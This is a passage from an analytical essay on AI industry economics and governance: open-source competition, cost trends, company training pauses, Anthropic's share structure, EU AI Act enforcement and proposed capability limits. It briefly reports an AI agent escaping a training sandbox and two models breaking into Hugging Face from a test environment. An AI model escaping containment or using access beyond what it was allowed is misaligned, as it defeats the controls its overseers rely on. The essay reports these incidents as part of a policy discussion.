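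Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI would win, because open-source developers were overtaking both. He pointed first to LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone leaked the weights within about a week, and outsiders began improving the models rapidly.

They relied heavily on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Changing a trained model normally means adjusting huge tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table unchanged and learns a correction, which it stores as two narrow tables that multiply together to make a full-sized one. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. Two tables 4,096 long and eight wide have about 65,500 in total, or 256 times fewer. Sernau said the reduction could be as high as several thousand times. A hobbyist could therefore adapt a language model in an evening on a good laptop,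 and other people could add their own corrections on top.

A group from several universities spent $300 training Vicuna, a chatbot that supposedly matched Google's Bard. Berkeley researchers spent $100 on another, Koala, and asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's. More than half the time, people preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and work with outside developers.

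But the $300 did not include what Meta had spent on LLaMA. Vicuna's developers also trained it on conversations that users had posted from ChatGPT, so they benefited from OpenAI's spending too. The claim about Bard also relied on GPT-4's grading, a method Sernau called "suspect". He had shown that adapting a good model was cheap, but not that anyone could build one.

He also did not expect power to spread evenly. He named Meta as the one clear winner because it could use outsiders' free improvements to its model directly in its own products. Stanford's Hazy Research (2023) replied that the large companies' technical advantages were eroding, but that their advantages in business and resources were "not going anywhere". The author used ChatGPT regularly but still knew few people who searched with Bing.

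Sernau was right about Google for a while. In August 2026 the head of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Some open Chinese models were among those ahead. By then, Google had taken part of Sernau's advice. It publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, which people have downloaded more than 900 million times, but keeps its main Gemini models closed.

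His forecast for OpenAI has not come true. More than three years later, the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. The closest open models also come from well-equipped laboratories, mostly Chinese, rather than from individuals with laptops.

### Matching an old model and building the best one

Sernau and the AI Now Institute were largely talking about different costs. One is the cost of getting a model to do something that models could already do last year, and it is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over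 18 months at Epoch AI's average rate.

These are the costs of using a model, and they can fall quickly even if the next model costs more to build. The table lists them alongside the other costs.

| What the money buys | Evidence | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model of fixed ability | 30 cents a question, then 0.04 cents | Falling about 13-fold a year |
| Adapting someone else's model | Vicuna, $300 in 2023 | Cheap once somebody has paid for the original |
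| Training a new leading model | Epoch AI's estimate, cited by MacKenzie | Computation growing four- to fivefold a year |

Suppose the best model today costs $100 million to train, the cost of building an equally good one falls by three quarters each year, and each year's new best model costs two and a half times as much as the last. After three years, a newcomer could match today's best model for about $1.6 million, but the new best model would cost about $1.6 billion.

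How much this concentrates the market depends on what customers need. A company that wants to summarise its letters can use a model with last year's capabilities and choose among many suppliers, while one that needs the most capable model has very few options.

The largest firms are spending as if the second kind of customer, or enormous demand of some kind, will pay for it all. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, roughly three quarters of the annual American defence budget. Some of that is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but no start-up could match it from its own revenue. MacKenzie warns that much of the money going into AI infrastructure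 may be wasted.

Spending the most has not guaranteed the best model. Google fell behind in the summer of 2026 despite having its own chips, its own cloud and some of the world's best researchers. Gemini 4 has since closed much of the gap. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked that model third, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best. Both of those rivals grew by using other firms' data centres. Google backs Anthropic and supplies it with computing, so Google can make money even when a customer chooses Anthropic's model over its own.

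## Who decides how fast frontier AI is developed

On 16 September 2026 Hern discussed whether AI was becoming uncontrollably powerful, and whether a pause in its development was "possible or feasible", on The Intelligence, The Economist's daily podcast. The notes to the episode, *The end of the world is AI?*, list human extinction, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as topics for his part, but do not include his answers. They also link to an Economist article from the day before, without naming its author. The article's title suggests that making AI safer is possible, but that agreeing to do so may not be.

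By the end of November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that they had held back work on their most advanced models. This answered part of his question, since it showed that a single company can clearly pause for a short time. It is much less clear whether anyone can arrange a longer pause that covers every company.

### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training. The company said it did this "at a real competitive cost", in a statement quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

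Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, without an incident prompting it to do so. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary.

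*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted to the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial". He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

That is a fair measure of how much the delay might hurt Anthropic, but not of how much it slows AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, modelled the effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the delayed run will probably start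 with better methods than it would have had in November.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's group expects these waits to matter more than the pretraining delay, provided companies keep applying them as AI takes over more of AI research.

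| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and the second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The comparison is still useful. A wait applies again to each new model, and it keeps the newest, most capable model out of the work that speeds up everything else.

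The six-week delay will also have been worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its weights much harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company more than the delay does.

Each company decided for itself when to stop and what would justify starting again. Their larger promises also leave the decision to them. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender humanity's control over its future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both promises depend on the judgement of people who have staked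 their careers on the belief that AI can be built safely.

### Who could overrule Amodei

Sundar Pichai has the final say over Google DeepMind. Anthropic has divided the power more elaborately. The share structure in its October 2026 filing to go public, which Lichtenberg (2026) described in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, has five classes of stock. Four of them matter here:

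- **Class A** is the stock the public can buy. All the Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.
- **Class F** is a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds it.
- **Class T** is also a single share. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees, elect a majority of the board.
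- **Class N** has the same economic rights as Class A but no vote, except where the law requires one. Amazon and Google hold this class.

The founders' voting power depends little on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, or nearly 1.7 billion between them. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that the founders own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would then own about 2% of the company but still hold 50.1% of the vote.

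Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". But if most of the seven founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so the public shareholders would decide. The founders lose their share of the vote once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

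But shareholders don't vote on training runs. The board can replace the chief executive, which makes the trust the most important outside check on how fast Amodei develops AI. The trust's share carries no economic rights, so the trust gains nothing through it if Anthropic grows faster. The trust has one empty seat and four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

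OpenAI's non-profit board also had the legal power to remove a chief executive, but Altman was back within days of his removal. Anthropic's trustees would have one advantage over that board, because no single Anthropic investor has Microsoft's position. But if the staff sided with Amodei, the trustees could be running a company whose researchers were leaving.

Investors have less formal power at Anthropic than Microsoft had at OpenAI, but Anthropic still needs their money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) said the company was expected to spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burned billions of dollars. Shareholders who lose patience can sell, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduces the value of its staff's shares. Google and Amazon can also influence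 the company because they supply it with computing power, whether or not they have a vote.

The founders' control therefore lets them slow down even if shareholders want faster growth, or speed up even if shareholders think the company is being reckless. People who trust the founders will probably like this arrangement, but it offers very little to anyone who doesn't.

### What governments can do

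In November 2023, while Altman's future was unsettled, Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* argued that "a tiny cadre" of technology leaders, companies and venture capitalists controlled AI while public oversight lagged. Governments have gained more power since then, particularly in Europe.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

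The Commission can also demand technical documents and order a company to correct a problem, according to 高's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that developers of the most advanced models must address several kinds of risk, including loss of human control. That duty comes closest to the concerns behind the autumn's pauses.

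These powers are considerable on paper, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before they took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, which may help it hear about the next incident sooner.

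Europe has the most leverage over models that companies want to sell there. A laboratory could keep its newest model in California and use it only for its own research, which is the use that waiting periods would restrict. The American government is better placed to regulate that use.

Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators (independent inspectors with roughly an employee's access), and a waiting period. He also wants it to let the government block the training, internal use, or commercial release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, but without a law it could end the arrangement.

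Lifland supported the first three measures and also thought the government should have the power to block models. But he doubted that any procedure could avoid contested judgements, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks. His group would rather limit how much computing companies use for AI research. Officials could check that more easily than whether a model's safeguards are good enough, although they would still have to decide what counts as research.

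Amodei also opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further in most areas, or to weaken companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points, though otherwise critical of Anthropic's strategy. Liability can make a company more careful, but a court usually considers harm only after it has happened, which is little use if the harm is a catastrophe.

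### Competition or agreement

Altman and Brockman proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

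They suggested measuring progress by perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. If a model gives the correct word probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three successive words, the geometric mean is 1/4, and perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

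The measure is precise and takes little computing, but companies could compare scores only if they used the same text and none of their models had trained on it. Two models with the same score might also have very different abilities, because later training and extra computing can make a model much better at using what it has learned. Constantin noted larger gaps in the proposal, which has no figure for the first limit, no one assigned to check compliance and no stated consequence for a company that breaks the rules.

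The case for some kind of agreement is nevertheless strong. If three laboratories are each two months ahead of the next, a leader that stops alone for three months falls to second place, but all three keep their positions if they stop together. This works only if each can see that the others have stopped, which is much easier to arrange among three companies than among thirty. The concentration that earlier gave reason to worry about Microsoft and Google is therefore an advantage here.

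It also means the companies subject to the limits would have the most influence over where to set them. They know their models best and could choose safeguards that they can afford but a newcomer cannot. Competition authorities are normally, and rightly, suspicious when rivals agree to hold back their products. An agreement to delay a dangerous model could look very much like an agreement to keep selling the old one. Outside inspectors and public rules would make it easier to tell the difference.

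In the same proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman also acknowledged that competition drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". With several laboratories, customers can leave one they distrust, and no single chief executive decides what AI everyone gets. But each company then has reason to fear that its own caution will let a competitor take the lead.

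Amodei thinks competition can also encourage caution, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

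Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a poor trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also suspected that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei's evidence comes from his own recruits, so it is hard to know how large the effect is. The effect is plausible for practices that are easy to copy, but much less so for a delay that makes a company lose its lead.

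An agreement among American companies would also leave out China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He favours export controls and international coordination, and welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

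Lifland and Amodei differ most on how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Lifland expects it to take many years of slower development. If the American lead is six to twelve months, as Amodei believes, American companies could slow down until it was gone and still have most of that work left. Amodei appears to think a domestic slowdown could be enough, though he has not said how long it would need to last.
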